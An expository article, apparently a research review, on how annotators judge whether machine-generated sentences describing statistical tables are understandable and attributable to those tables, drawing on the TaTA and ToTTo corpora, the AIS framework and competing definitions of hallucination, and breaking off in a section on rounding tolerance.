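# Judging whether generated sentences are understandable and faithful to statistical tables

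## From a statistical table to a sentence that has to be checked

In table-to-text generation, a computer writes a sentence or short text that describes the content of a table. It belongs to data-to-text generation, an older field whose products include weather reports, news items and the answers of virtual assistants. In earlier systems, one component chose what to report and another put it into words. Neural language models do both at once. They usually write fluently, but accuracy is their weaker point, and a well-formed sentence can misstate the numbers it describes.

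To find out how often that happens, researchers show people the sentence and the table together and ask whether the sentence is understandable and whether it is attributable to the table, meaning that the table and its title, headers and unit of measure support everything the sentence conveys. *TATA* (Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues, 2022) presents a corpus of health-survey tables, TaTA (Table-to-Text in African languages), that includes answers to both questions.

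### One table, written two ways

This small statistical table comes from TaTA. Its title is "Ownership of House and Land".

| Percent of women and men aged 15–49 who: | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Own a home | 18 | 40 |
| Own land | 15 | 34 |

Both rows count people who own the property alone or jointly. The data come from the 2013 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, for which interviewers spoke to 38,948 women and 17,359 men. The numbers appear as a bar chart in National Population Commission and ICF International's *Gender in Nigeria* (2014), a short booklet of the survey's findings on women and men.

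A language model takes in a string of text, so the grid has to become a string first. Researchers call this step linearisation. Gehrmann and colleagues write the title, a vertical bar, the unit of measure and another bar. Then comes one bracket per cell, with the column header, the row header and the value in that order. With the row labels shortened, the ownership table looks like this:

`Ownership of House and Land | Percent of women and men aged 15–49 who: | (Women, Own a home, 18) (Men, Own a home, 40) (Women, Own land, 15) (Men, Own land, 34)`

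Each bracket, or triple, repeats its headers because a bare 18 would mean nothing without them. This makes the strings long. TaTA's data card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, includes a table of four childhood death rates across seven surveys, which needs 28 triples. Some charts produce tables with two levels of headers or none. Gehrmann and colleagues use a simple rule to find the headers, treating rows at the top of a table as column headers if their left-most cells are empty. They then include all the headers that apply to a cell in its triple.

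Newer studies often give models the table in an ordinary file format instead. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on tables in JSON, CSV and Markdown. A stronger model then looked for answers that cited a table value wrongly or left out values the question required. On a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, it found such errors in about 14% of answers when the tables were in JSON or Markdown and 17.5% when they were in CSV.

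### What can go wrong in a fluent sentence

Even four numbers allow many correct sentences. The booklet's writers observed that only 18% of women own a house, and that men are more than twice as likely to own one (40 divided by 18 is about 2.2). They also subtracted figures from 100 to report that 82% of women do not own a house and 85% do not own land, and that nearly two-thirds of men (66%) own no land. Gehrmann and colleagues list three of the booklet's sentences as human-written descriptions of this table. They include none of the sentences based on subtraction, though a system that produced one of those would still be right.

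Wrong sentences can look much like correct ones. "Only 15% of women own a house" uses a number from the row below. "Women are more than twice as likely as men to own a home" gives the right ratio but reverses men and women. "Women own less land because tradition stands in their way" adds a cause. That last claim may well be true. On the same page of the booklet, National Population Commission and ICF International name tradition and women's low social and economic status as limits on what women own. But the table's four percentages and their headers contain no evidence about causes, so someone who has only the table cannot confirm the claim.

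A generated text is faithful if it agrees with its source, and content that the source does not support is called hallucination. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of hallucination from a model trained to describe Wikipedia tables. According to the human-written description, the rugby team Western Province lost the 1939 Currie Cup to Transvaal by 17–6, but in the model's version Western Province won 17–6. The year, the team and the score are correct, and only a reader who goes back to the table will notice the mistake. Gehrmann and colleagues warned their annotators that a description may look very fluent and still contain inaccuracies that are hard to see at first glance.

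Models have improved a great deal since 2020, and the error rates of open models now vary widely. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kasner and Dušek that 76 to 86% of the texts from several 7-billion-parameter models contained at least one factual or semantic error. Those inputs were often long, such as several days of weather data, and a longer text gives more opportunities for error. On single-sentence descriptions of Wikipedia tables, Yang and colleagues found wrong or missing table values in 18% of Qwen3-8B's responses.

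Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, showed that a generated sentence can refer only to what is in a table and still be false. They asked four open models for statements with words like "all", "most" and "no" about 15-row tables of invented data. For every model, at least 96% of the statements mentioned only things in the table, but many were false. Human annotators accepted 56% of the statements from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and 96.5% of those from GPT-OSS-120B, the largest. Even at the higher rate, a survey report with a hundred such sentences would contain three or four false ones. The tables were small and artificial, and none of these results comes from the strongest commercial models, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the best current systems fail.

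### How Gehrmann and colleagues built TaTA

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program has carried out more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries, on subjects such as fertility, nutrition and the health of mothers and children. It publishes many of the results as PDF reports, with charts and a few sentences of commentary beside them. The US aid agency USAID funded the work for 40 years, until February 2025. The program now depends on temporary funding, including a three-year Gates Foundation grant. It offers only some of its former services, but its data are still free.

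Gehrmann and colleagues took 71 of these reports, published between 1990 and 2021, of which 22 were available only in English and 49 in English and a second language. Paid annotators went through each PDF, retyped all charts except those about HIV as spreadsheet tables, and copied the nearby sentences that described them. They often did not speak the second language, so they relied on the matching layout of the two versions, counting full stops and looking for the same numbers and similar place names. Each annotator had two or three rounds of training, during which the researchers gave feedback on 558 tables.

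The annotators copied only sentences that referred to the chart's data, but they had to copy the whole sentence even if the chart supported only part of it. This preserved the survey writers' published wording, but it also let material into the corpus that no one can trace to the table, which is one reason some of the human-written descriptions fail the annotators' tests.

Professional translators then translated the English text into whichever languages were missing, so that the same tables exist in Arabic, English, French, Hausa, Igbo, Portuguese, Swahili and Yorùbá. Most of the non-English text is therefore translated. In the training data, only 25 of the 866 Yorùbá examples and 32 of the 866 Igbo ones come directly from a published report, and Gehrmann and colleagues accept that some of the wording may show signs of translation. The team also transcribed English–Russian reports and set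 aside 100 tables to test how a system performs in Russian, a language with no training data.

Excluding Russian, TaTA has 6,962 tables for training, 752 for development and 763 for testing, counting each language version separately. All versions of a table are in the same set, so a system is never trained on a test table in another language. The average table has 11 cells, and the largest has 378. Some training tables have no description, but every development and test table has at least three. The researchers preferred tables with many descriptions for testing because these should cover more of the correct statements one could write.

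They also checked whether the descriptions might have appeared in the systems' training data. Fewer than 2% of the development and test descriptions shared a run of 15 tokens with mC4, the web text used to train their models, compared with an estimated 45% for a widely used collection of grammatically annotated text. The 2022 systems were therefore very unlikely to be reproducing memorized descriptions. A model whose training began after TaTA went online may well have been trained on it.

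### Systems, references and metrics

The 2022 study evaluated three versions of mT5, a Google model trained on web text in 101 languages. The first, mT5-small, has 300 million parameters. The second is the same size but was also trained on text in around 250 languages of Sub-Saharan Africa, and the third, mT5-XXL, has 13 billion parameters. All three were then trained on TaTA. Researchers today more often give a general-purpose model the table and an instruction, with no special training, so the mT5 scores are now of historical interest. The sentences the models produced are still useful for testing human judgments and metrics.

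For each development and test table, an annotator fluent in the language judged one output (a generated sentence) from each system and one human-written description. Human-written descriptions, called references, serve as training examples and as a standard of comparison for outputs.

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic scores, called metrics. A reference-based metric compares the output with one or more references. A reference-free metric compares it with the source table, which is also called quality estimation. For example, the booklet correctly says that six in ten men do not own a house. A reference-based metric would score this remark by its resemblance to the three references for the ownership table, none of which contains that figure. A reference-free metric would have to connect the remark with the 40 in the table. One reference-free metric is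 TAPEX, a model that has learned to decide whether a statement follows from a table. Onderková and colleagues use it in *FreshTab* (2025), a benchmark for table descriptions by large language models.

Either kind can be wrong. Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues (2023) add in the conference version of *TATA* that researchers always need to validate a metric for their particular use. That means comparing its scores with human judgements of the same sentences.

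### ToTTo, the other main corpus

ToTTo, the source of the Currie Cup example, is the other main corpus with human judgements of this kind. It is entirely in English and far larger than TaTA, with 120,761 training examples from Wikipedia and 7,700 each for development and testing. Each table comes with a few highlighted cells, which the system has to describe in one sentence. Half of the tables have at least 87 cells, but typically only three are highlighted, so the highlighting makes much of the choice of subject that TaTA leaves to the system.

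The references were also produced differently. Parikh and colleagues started from real Wikipedia sentences and had annotators cut them down to what the table supports. One sentence began with a German under-23 title, then said that "she" was selected to run at the 1995 World Championships. The table had nothing about the title, so an annotator deleted it and replaced "she" with "Gabriele Becker". A second group of annotators corrected the grammar. This produces a cleaner reference than copying the sentence whole. Gehrmann and colleagues objected that text can become unnatural when crowdworkers help write it, and they preferred to transcribe what the survey writers had published.

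In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin and colleagues applied their questions about meaning and attribution to ToTTo. Annotators judged 200 outputs from each of five models, as well as 200 references. TaTA's questions are a variant of theirs. ToTTo is still in use, for example in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026), which reports a human check of 30 outputs per model. In that check, extra training on the task lowered one model's share of faithful sentences from 47% to 27%, but with so few sentences the drop is only suggestive.

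However, ToTTo is an imperfect substitute for survey data. Sports and countries make up more than half of its topics, and many of its cells contain names, places and dates. A model can handle these well and still compare percentages incorrectly.

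## What makes a generated sentence understandable

TaTA's annotators decide whether they can tell what a sentence is meant to say before they check any figures. Rashkin and colleagues also judge understandability first, but their standard is stricter, so a sentence can pass TaTA's test and fail theirs.

### Two definitions

Gehrmann and colleagues ask annotators whether they agree with the statement "The text is understandable". A description fails if it is "not comprehensible due to significantly malformed phrasing". Annotators may look at the table for context, but they must ignore the other descriptions of that table, which might explain an unclear word. Minor grammatical mistakes are acceptable. A stray "However" at the start is also acceptable, which is sensible because the corpus's sentences come from running paragraphs. An annotator who cannot decide enters −1. An annotator who answers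 no stops work on that sentence and skips the question about attribution.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* describes a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Annotators first see the generated sentence without the table or its title and answer the question "Is all of the information relayed by the system caption interpretable to you?" They answer no if the phrasing is too malformed to follow, a noun has no clear reference, or the sentence lacks context. If they are unsure of the intended meaning, they should lean towards no. They flag badly corrupted text, such as a temperature with question marks in place of a symbol, and flagged sentences are excluded from the scores.

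For Rashkin and colleagues, a sentence is uninterpretable if readers can't tell, in its context, what would make it true. In a conversation, the earlier turns are part of the context, so "25 years old" is understandable as an answer to a question about George Harrison's age. A table description has no earlier turns, so they treat its context as empty, and annotators see the table only later, as evidence. In TaTA, the table can also supply context.

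### The same sentences under both rules

In the comparison below, a verdict is "published" if the researchers give it in their instructions and "inferred" if it follows from their rules but they do not state it.

| Sentence | TaTA: understandable? | AIS: interpretable? |
|---|---|---|
| "Bradman scored 299." | Yes (inferred) | No (published) |
| "Mikhnevich and Avdeyeva finished with 19.66 metres." | Yes (inferred) | No (published) |
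| The same caption with the competition named | Yes (inferred) | Yes (published) |
| "The proportion of women declined by 30%" | No (published) | No (inferred) |
| "This is particularly clear in the median ages at which events take place…" | No (published) | No (inferred) |
| "These differentials in fertility are closely associated with disparities in educational levels…" | Yes (published) | No (inferred) |

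Rashkin and colleagues reject the Bradman caption because it leaves out what he scored in. A cricket follower would guess that he scored runs but still would not know in which match. The short caption about Mikhnevich and Avdeyeva also leaves out the event, while the longer one names it as the women's shot put at the 2009 World Championships in Athletics. A TaTA annotator could get the missing details from the table, so all three captions should pass.

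Gehrmann and colleagues use the sentence about a 30% decline as an example of text with an unclear reference. The sentence is grammatical, so their definition, which mentions only malformed phrasing, is narrower than their examples. They print the sentence without a table. If it appeared beside a table showing the percentage of women who married before 18 in two surveys, an annotator might well work out which proportion had fallen. The instructions don't specify how hard annotators should try to work out what a sentence refers to.

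The last two sentences in the comparison accompany the same example table of fertility rates in Kenya by province and education. Both refer to something outside the sentence. Gehrmann and colleagues reject one because readers can't tell what "This" means, but accept the other, which refers to "These differentials in fertility", probably because the table shows those differences. Without the table, a reader would not know whose fertility the accepted sentence is about.

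The two tests also differ on grammar. "George A. Gillett was a New Zealand dual-code international rugby" fails the AIS test because a noun seems to be missing. Most readers would fill in "player", and the sentence would probably pass TaTA's test, which allows minor mistakes.

### Understandable, grammatical and true

A sentence can be fluent and grammatical without being understandable. AIS annotators rejected a sentence that gave a population of 798 at the 2010 census, up from 648 ten years earlier, because it did not name the place. One of the small TaTA models produced a worse failure, a sentence claiming that most women aged 30–49 were "twice as likely to be fed the first birth". It is grammatical, but a reader could not make sense of it even with a table.

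Readers can also understand text that is ungrammatical. *SEAHORSE* (2023) presents 96,645 summaries in six languages, each with human ratings on up to six questions. Raters first decide whether they can read and understand the summary. If they can, they rate repetition and grammar, and only then see the source article and judge attribution. For one set of Spanish news summaries from a version of PaLM, Google's large language model, raters found 99% comprehensible but only 2% grammatical. This gap probably comes from one small fault repeated in almost every summary.

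A sentence can be understandable even if it is false. Gehrmann and colleagues tell annotators not to answer no because a sentence is factually wrong, so "Women are more than twice as likely as men to own a home" is understandable even though the ownership table shows the opposite. The AIS instructions include a similar case, a caption that swaps the first-week sales of two hip-hop albums. The caption is clear enough to check, and it fails only when the annotator compares it with the table.

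In the overall *SEAHORSE* results, raters found 97% of the human-written summaries comprehensible, 91% grammatical and 54% attributable to the article. For summaries by PaLM, which was given a single example, the figures were 88%, 79% and 71%. PaLM's summaries were less often comprehensible than the human ones but more often supported by the source, probably because the model tended to copy from the article.

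TaTA has no separate question about grammar, so its scores cannot distinguish a polished sentence from a clumsy one that annotators could barely understand.

### Why this question comes first

To check a sentence against a table, an annotator has to know what the sentence claims. If its meaning is unclear, the annotator has to guess the meaning and check that guess. Annotators who guess differently may disagree about attribution even if they read the table the same way.

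Durmus, He and Diab (2020) report in *FEQA* that workers in a pilot study of news summaries could not agree on whether "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday" was faithful to its source. If the article reports a 5–3 win for Chelsea over another club, the sentence has the winner and the score right but describes an impossible match.

The researchers therefore added an earlier step in which five workers saw each sentence without the article and chose between "meaningful" and "nonsensical". Those who found it meaningful also said whether it was grammatical or had minor problems. A sentence was eligible for the faithfulness question only if at least four of the five workers had called it meaningful. This separates sentences that make no sense, small grammatical errors, and clear statements that are wrong, which a single verdict would mix together.

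Durmus and colleagues call the results of this step "grammaticality", but the score is the share of workers who chose "meaningful". Several of the sentences they list as nonsensical are grammatical, including one in which Johnny Depp's management group sues his management group. Because the label can be misleading, comparisons of scores across studies should take into account the question the annotators answered.

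Their test is also easier to pass than the AIS test, even though workers in both studies judge the sentence without its source. "Bradman scored 299." is a complete sentence and makes sense, so it would presumably count as meaningful. It would probably also satisfy a *SEAHORSE* rater, who only has to be able to read and understand the text. The AIS test is therefore strict both because it hides the source and because it requires *all* the information to be clear.

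### Should annotators see the table?

Rashkin and colleagues base their case for hiding the source on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners, expecting a speaker to make sense, fill in whatever the speaker leaves out. Annotators may do the same with a generated sentence, especially if the missing details are on the screen, and so rate it as more understandable than it is.

The researchers report that hiding the source was crucial for strict judgements, but they give no figures for the difference it made. Some leniency remained even when the source was hidden. When two of the researchers rated a sample of news summaries, they rejected some vague ones that the regular annotators had accepted.

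The main objection is that people who read a survey report also see the table. "Only 18% of women own a house" mentions neither a country nor a year, but it doesn't need to in a booklet called *Gender in Nigeria*. It would probably still fail the AIS rule. Rashkin and colleagues reject "There are 87,814 Albanians, 624 Serbs and 361 Roma" for the same kind of omission, since a reader cannot tell which place the numbers describe.

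Applying the AIS rule to TaTA would also make it hard for systems to be both understandable and faithful. The ownership table's title, headers and unit of measure never mention Nigeria, so a system that added "in Nigeria" to make its sentence clearer would be stating something the table does not support. This is less of a problem in ToTTo, where the system also receives the Wikipedia page and section titles, which often name the place or event.

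The better rule depends on where the sentence will appear. If a virtual assistant reads a statistic aloud, the listener has no table, so the sentence has to be clear by itself. A sentence printed under a chart can leave more out. Researchers studying both uses could ask raters whether each sentence is understandable before showing them the table, and again afterward. A sentence that passed only the second time would be usable only beside its table.

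### How the first test changes the results

Suppose a system writes 100 sentences. Seventy are clear and correct, ten are clear but wrong, fifteen are correct but understandable only with the table, and five are gibberish. If annotators can see the table, they judge attribution for 95 sentences and pass 85. If the table is hidden and the AIS rule applies, they judge attribution for 80 and pass 70.

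Among the sentences accepted as understandable, the attribution rate barely changes, from 89% to 88%. The share of all 100 sentences that pass both tests, called the U+A ("understandable and attributable") rate in TaTA, drops from 85% to 70%. Reporting only the attribution rate among accepted sentences would leave out most of the difference.

In the AIS results for ToTTo, 78.9% of sentences from ByT5-Base, a model that reads text as raw bytes, were interpretable, compared with 91.1% for the related model T5-Base. Among the interpretable sentences, ByT5-Base did slightly better, with 88.5% attributable compared with 86.6% for T5-Base. Multiplying the two rates for each model shows that about 70% of ByT5-Base's sentences passed both tests, compared with about 79% of T5-Base's.

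Human-written sentences can also fail this check. Under the AIS rule, annotators found 83.9% of ToTTo's references interpretable, so about one in six failed before anyone compared it with its table. In TaTA, annotators found 95% of the English references understandable. The texts and annotators also differed, so the choice of rule may explain only part of the gap.

When the understandability test is lenient, unclear sentences can pass it and then fail on attribution. Gehrmann and colleagues report that unclear referring expressions were a common reason for references to fail on attribution. AIS annotators would probably have rejected many of these sentences earlier as uninterpretable. Such a sentence fails overall under either system, but TaTA counts it as an attribution error, so a low attribution score there can partly reflect vague wording as well as wrong numbers.

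## What it means for a sentence to be attributable to a table

Once annotators know what a sentence claims, they decide whether the table supports it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin and colleagues base that decision on whether it would be right to say "According to the table" and then repeat the sentence. This everyday test works only for a sentence with a definite meaning, so much of the formal definition of attribution concerns how a hearer arrives at that meaning.

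### The definition step by step

The simplest case is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that people can interpret once they know its date. An example is "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which is missing only the date. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because readers can't tell who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues also exclude "George Harrison was 25 years old" because it doesn't specify which point in his life it describes.

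Many sentences depend on their linguistic context, the sentences that came before them. From that context and the time when the sentence is said, a hearer can work out its explicature, a paraphrase that is true under the same conditions but makes sense without the earlier sentences. A sentence that can't be interpreted has no explicature. If "25 years old" answers a question about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out, the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and annotators check this full statement.

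The full definition covers a sentence *s* in a context *c*, which consists of the earlier sentences and a time *t*. With *E(c, s)* standing for the explicature, *s* is attributable if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies *P*, the parts of a larger body of sources that serve as evidence for *s*.
2. *s* is interpretable in *c*.
3. *E(c, s)* is a standalone proposition.
4. A "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*", taking *t* as the time.

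Rashkin and colleagues do not say how high the level of confidence should be. Their annotators answered yes or no, with instructions to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text.

### Applying it to the ownership table

For the ownership table, *P* contains the four percentages, the column headers (women and men), the row headers (owning a home or land, "alone or jointly"), the title and the unit of measure. The headers and unit matter as much as the numbers. Rashkin and colleagues describe a table on the 1825 election of Costa Rica's head of state, which lists an 8 for Juan Mora Fernández under Cartago and another under Heredia. A caption that called these numbers "seats" was not attributable, because neither the table nor its descriptions identify what the numbers count.

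The sentence "Men are more than twice as likely to own land" doesn't say whom men are compared with, so the hearer supplies "than women". The unit of measure shows that "men" means men aged 15–49 and that "likely" refers to a percentage of that group, and the row header shows that "own" includes joint ownership. The explicature is therefore something like "The percentage of men aged 15–49 who own land, alone or jointly, is more than twice the percentage of women aged 15–49 who do". Since 34% is about 2.3 times 15%, a hearer can affirm that the explicature is true according to the table.

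TaTA, unlike AIS, lets annotators use the table to fill in details missing from the sentence, here the age range and the joint ownership. The table will then support those details because they came from it. A reader without the table might think the sentence includes men of 60, for whom the table has no data, but a TaTA annotator reads the age limit into the sentence and judges it attributable.

### One unsupported detail fails the whole sentence

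TaTA's second question is whether the table, together with its title and unit of measure, fully supports everything in the sentence. Gehrmann and colleagues tell annotators to answer no for "even a single error". They allow slight rounding, and they accept a sentence whose only fault is a reference such as "Figure 2 shows", because survey reports often contain these references and annotators cannot check them against the table.

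AIS is just as strict about additions. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and a response with "late 1904" fails because of the word "late".

The main argument for the rule is that a reader cannot tell which part of a sentence is wrong. One of TaTA's example descriptions gives fertility rates for three Kenyan provinces: 2.8 children per woman in Nairobi, 3.4 in Central and 5.9 in North Eastern. If a system wrote 4.3 for Central, the sentence would read just as well, and a reader who suspected an error would have to check all three figures. Rashkin and colleagues add that accurate statements can still mislead in combination, for instance if a summary puts events in the wrong order. They therefore judge the whole output, even when it has several sentences.

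The argument against the rule is that it gives one slip the same score as total invention. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to yes/no verdicts because some errors do far more harm than others. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same error about the patient's wife would probably do little harm. A system that makes more errors can therefore be better if fewer of them are dangerous.

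The all-or-nothing rule also favours short sentences. If a system gets each figure right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a sentence with eight figures passes only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Putting fewer figures in each sentence could raise the system's score without making it any more accurate. All-or-nothing verdicts are useful for deciding whether an editor can print a sentence unchanged, but they are a poor guide to how much correction a failed sentence needs. Rashkin and colleagues accept that some uses call for finer measures, but defend the yes/no question as easier for annotators.

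### Truth, entailment, relevance and completeness

An attributable sentence can be false. If a transcriber had typed 81 instead of 18 in the ownership table, "81% of women own a home" would be attributable to it. The survey's interviewers spoke to 38,948 women, but a sentence saying so would not be attributable, because that number is not in the table. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to disregard whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which they leave to a separate evaluation. They describe checking a text against a known source as necessary but not sufficient for ensuring the text's quality.

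Attribution is close to logical entailment. A table *T* entails a sentence *s*, written *T* ⊨ *s*, if *s* is true in every situation that fits the table. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) classifies outputs by whether the input entails the output, the output entails the input, and the two contradict each other. "Only 18% of women own a home" follows from the ownership table but contains less information. A sentence that repeated the whole table and added that the survey took place in 2013 would contain more than the table supports. "Women own less land because tradition stands in their way" neither follows from the table nor contradicts it, and "Women are more than twice as likely as men to own a home" contradicts it. Only the first of these four sentences is attributable to the table.

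A sentence can follow from a table and still not be attributable to it. "At least 5% of women own land" follows from the table's 15%, but it suggests a figure much nearer 5%, and under the AIS instructions a sentence with misleading wording is not attributable. Reiter gives the example of a basketball report which says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but "added" implies that he played for the Grizzlies, when he played for the other team.

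A hearer may accept a sentence that does not strictly follow from the source. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a sentence saying that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to reach this conclusion the hearer must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

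A sentence can be attributable to a table without being relevant. In ToTTo, a caption that ignores the highlighted cells but accurately describes others is still fully attributable. For example, if the highlighted cell gave the figure for women's land ownership, "40% of men own a home" would be attributable if the table supported it.

A sentence can be attributable to a table without reporting everything in it. "Only 18% of women own a home" omits three of the four percentages and still counts as attributable, which is reasonable when the task is to write one sentence. But omissions can mislead. Van Deemter cites the logicians' example of a man who boasts of a permanent job without mentioning that his employer is almost bankrupt. Under the AIS instructions, an output fails if it misrepresents the source by "missing important context", but the instructions include no general test for telling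 a harmful omission from ordinary selection.

### Faithfulness and hallucination

Researchers more often write about faithfulness and hallucination than about attribution. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats faithfulness and hallucination as opposites and reserves "factuality" for agreement with the facts of the world. Its definition of hallucination also includes nonsensical text, which TaTA's annotators would already have rejected as not understandable.

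They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their example, a basketball table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. A report that gives the team's record as 18–4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The claim that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic, because the table has no information about recent games.

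Other researchers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) classify hallucinations by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information from the source, and an extrinsic one adds information that is not in it. They count "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, although they say only that the article does not confirm the claim.

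*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the survey, later changed the definitions. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as content that contradicts the input or is not supported by it, and an extrinsic hallucination as content that is inconsistent with the model's training data.

*Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) uses "hallucination" only for invented information that does not directly contradict the data, and counts contradictions as a separate kind of error. Its annotators accept information missing from the data if the human-written reference contains it. In TaTA, where some references go beyond their tables, annotators following this rule would accept many unsupported claims.

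*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to bring the definitions together by asking researchers to specify a reference world, which fixes what counts as true, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the paper's opening example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is wrong if the passage is the reference world and right if the real world is.

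The comparison below applies these definitions to three false or unsupported sentences about the ownership table. The middle sentence uses only ideas from the table, but the table does not show how many men own both a home and land. The 34% who own land might all own homes, or none of them might.

| Definition | "Women are more than twice as likely as men to own a home" | "Most men who own a home also own land" | "Women own less land because tradition stands in their way" |
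|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* | Another kind of error | Hallucination | Hallucination, unless the reference includes it |
| Liu and colleagues, with the table as the reference world | Hallucination | Unknown | Unknown |
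| TaTA | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable |

Two sentences that TaTA rejects are not hallucinations under Liu and colleagues' definition, but they would be if a researcher stipulated that anything missing from the table counts as false. A "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how hallucination was defined, and researchers do not yet agree on a definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, but finds that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination use that definition.

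Researchers also disagree about whether unsupported additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may include correct outside knowledge if it improves the summary. One model correctly added "2016" to a summary about London's mayoral election, although the article did not give the year. Adding "in Nigeria" to a table description would be just as helpful.

But in the same study, which used BBC news articles and models from 2020 or earlier, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Today's models know much more, so that figure is out of date, but an annotator who has only the table still cannot tell a correct addition from a wrong one. For published statistics, it is safer to put the country and year in the table's title, where they become part of the evidence, than to let a system supply them from memory.

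### The hearer who does not exist

The fourth condition depends on a "generic hearer", but real annotators differ in what they know and how they read. Reiter reports that readers disagreed about whether "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" was a hallucination, because some took "frontcourt" to mean three basketball players and others two. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, a response says that Ann Veneman received an award, while the source refers only to "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators judged the response unsupported, presumably because the source might have been about another Veneman.

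Annotators may need background knowledge to judge whether a table supports a sentence. In one example from ToTTo, a model wrote that the baseball player Manny Trillo had a batting average of .263, 61 home runs, 571 runs batted in, 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases. The first three figures are right, but the table lists 1,780 under "G" and 1,562 under "H", so these are Trillo's games and hits. An annotator who did not know the abbreviations could find all five numbers in the table and pass the sentence.

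Another model wrote that Churchill "won the 1877 New York state election" with 371,798 votes, ahead of Tremain, Bostwick and Soule. All four belonged to the same party and were running for different offices. The model had compared figures along a row, but candidates for the same office are listed in a column. Churchill lost to his Democratic opponent, who had 383,062 votes. The text accompanying the table states that the entire Democratic ticket won, so an annotator could find the mistake by reading all of *P*, even without knowing how party tickets work.

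Annotators could also exclude a table by flagging it as requiring expert knowledge to judge. Rashkin and colleagues give a table of fluorine isotopes as an example, but they did not treat the baseball table this way. What counts as expertise therefore depends on the annotators, and a different team might have excluded different tables.

The AIS instructions also suggest a test borrowed from journalism, in which annotators imagine that they wrote the source and ask whether they would accept the sentence as an accurate representation of it. With the ownership table, this test could give a different answer from the "according to" test. The people who wrote the survey booklet blamed tradition for limiting what women own, so they might well accept a sentence that said so. But nobody could truthfully say "According to the table, tradition limits what women own". Annotators can avoid this problem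 by imagining an author who knows only what is in the table.

Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the generic hearer is an idealisation and that differences in annotators' culture and expertise are partly unavoidable. They had five annotators judge each example and used the majority answer, which makes the result depend less on one person's knowledge but does not reproduce the judgement of a generic hearer. They also added rules for recurring problems, such as when a surname is enough to identify someone. For the remaining cases, they note that journalists, researchers and judges also disagree legitimately, and suggest that future studies could separate unanimous verdicts from divided ones. TaTA had only one annotator per sentence, so each verdict depends more on that person's knowledge.

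The definition also covers only statements. "Did you know that only 18% of women own a home?" makes a claim that anyone could check against the table, but it fails the third condition because its explicature is a question. Rashkin and colleagues leave such cases to future work and suggest that annotators could judge what a question presupposes. They also doubt that strict attribution suits casual conversation, where people expect a system to be engaging as well as accurate. Neither limit matters much for survey reports, which consist almost entirely of statements.

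## Hard cases: rounding, comparison, calculation and cause

Attribution is easiest to judge when a sentence repeats a figure from the table, but survey writers often round figures, compare them, subtract one from another and comment on the result. TaTA's instructions cover some of these cases in a line or two and leave the rest to the annotator.

### How far a number can be off

Gehrmann and colleagues let annotators be lenient if a number is "off by a bit", but tell them to reject a sentence if any number "significantly deviates" from the table. The instructions include two examples, and the body of the paper includes a third.

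| Sentence | Table | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 14.3% |
| Two thirds | 65% | 1.7 points | 2.6% |
| Two thirds | 70% | 3.3 points | 4.8% |

A single limit on relative or absolute error gives odd results. To pass all three examples, a relative limit would have to be at least 14.3%, which would also allow "60%" for 70%. An absolute limit would have to be at least 3.3 points, which would also allow "0.5%" for 3.5%. Applying both limits excludes these two cases but still allows "37%" for 40%, which looks like a misreading rather than rounding.

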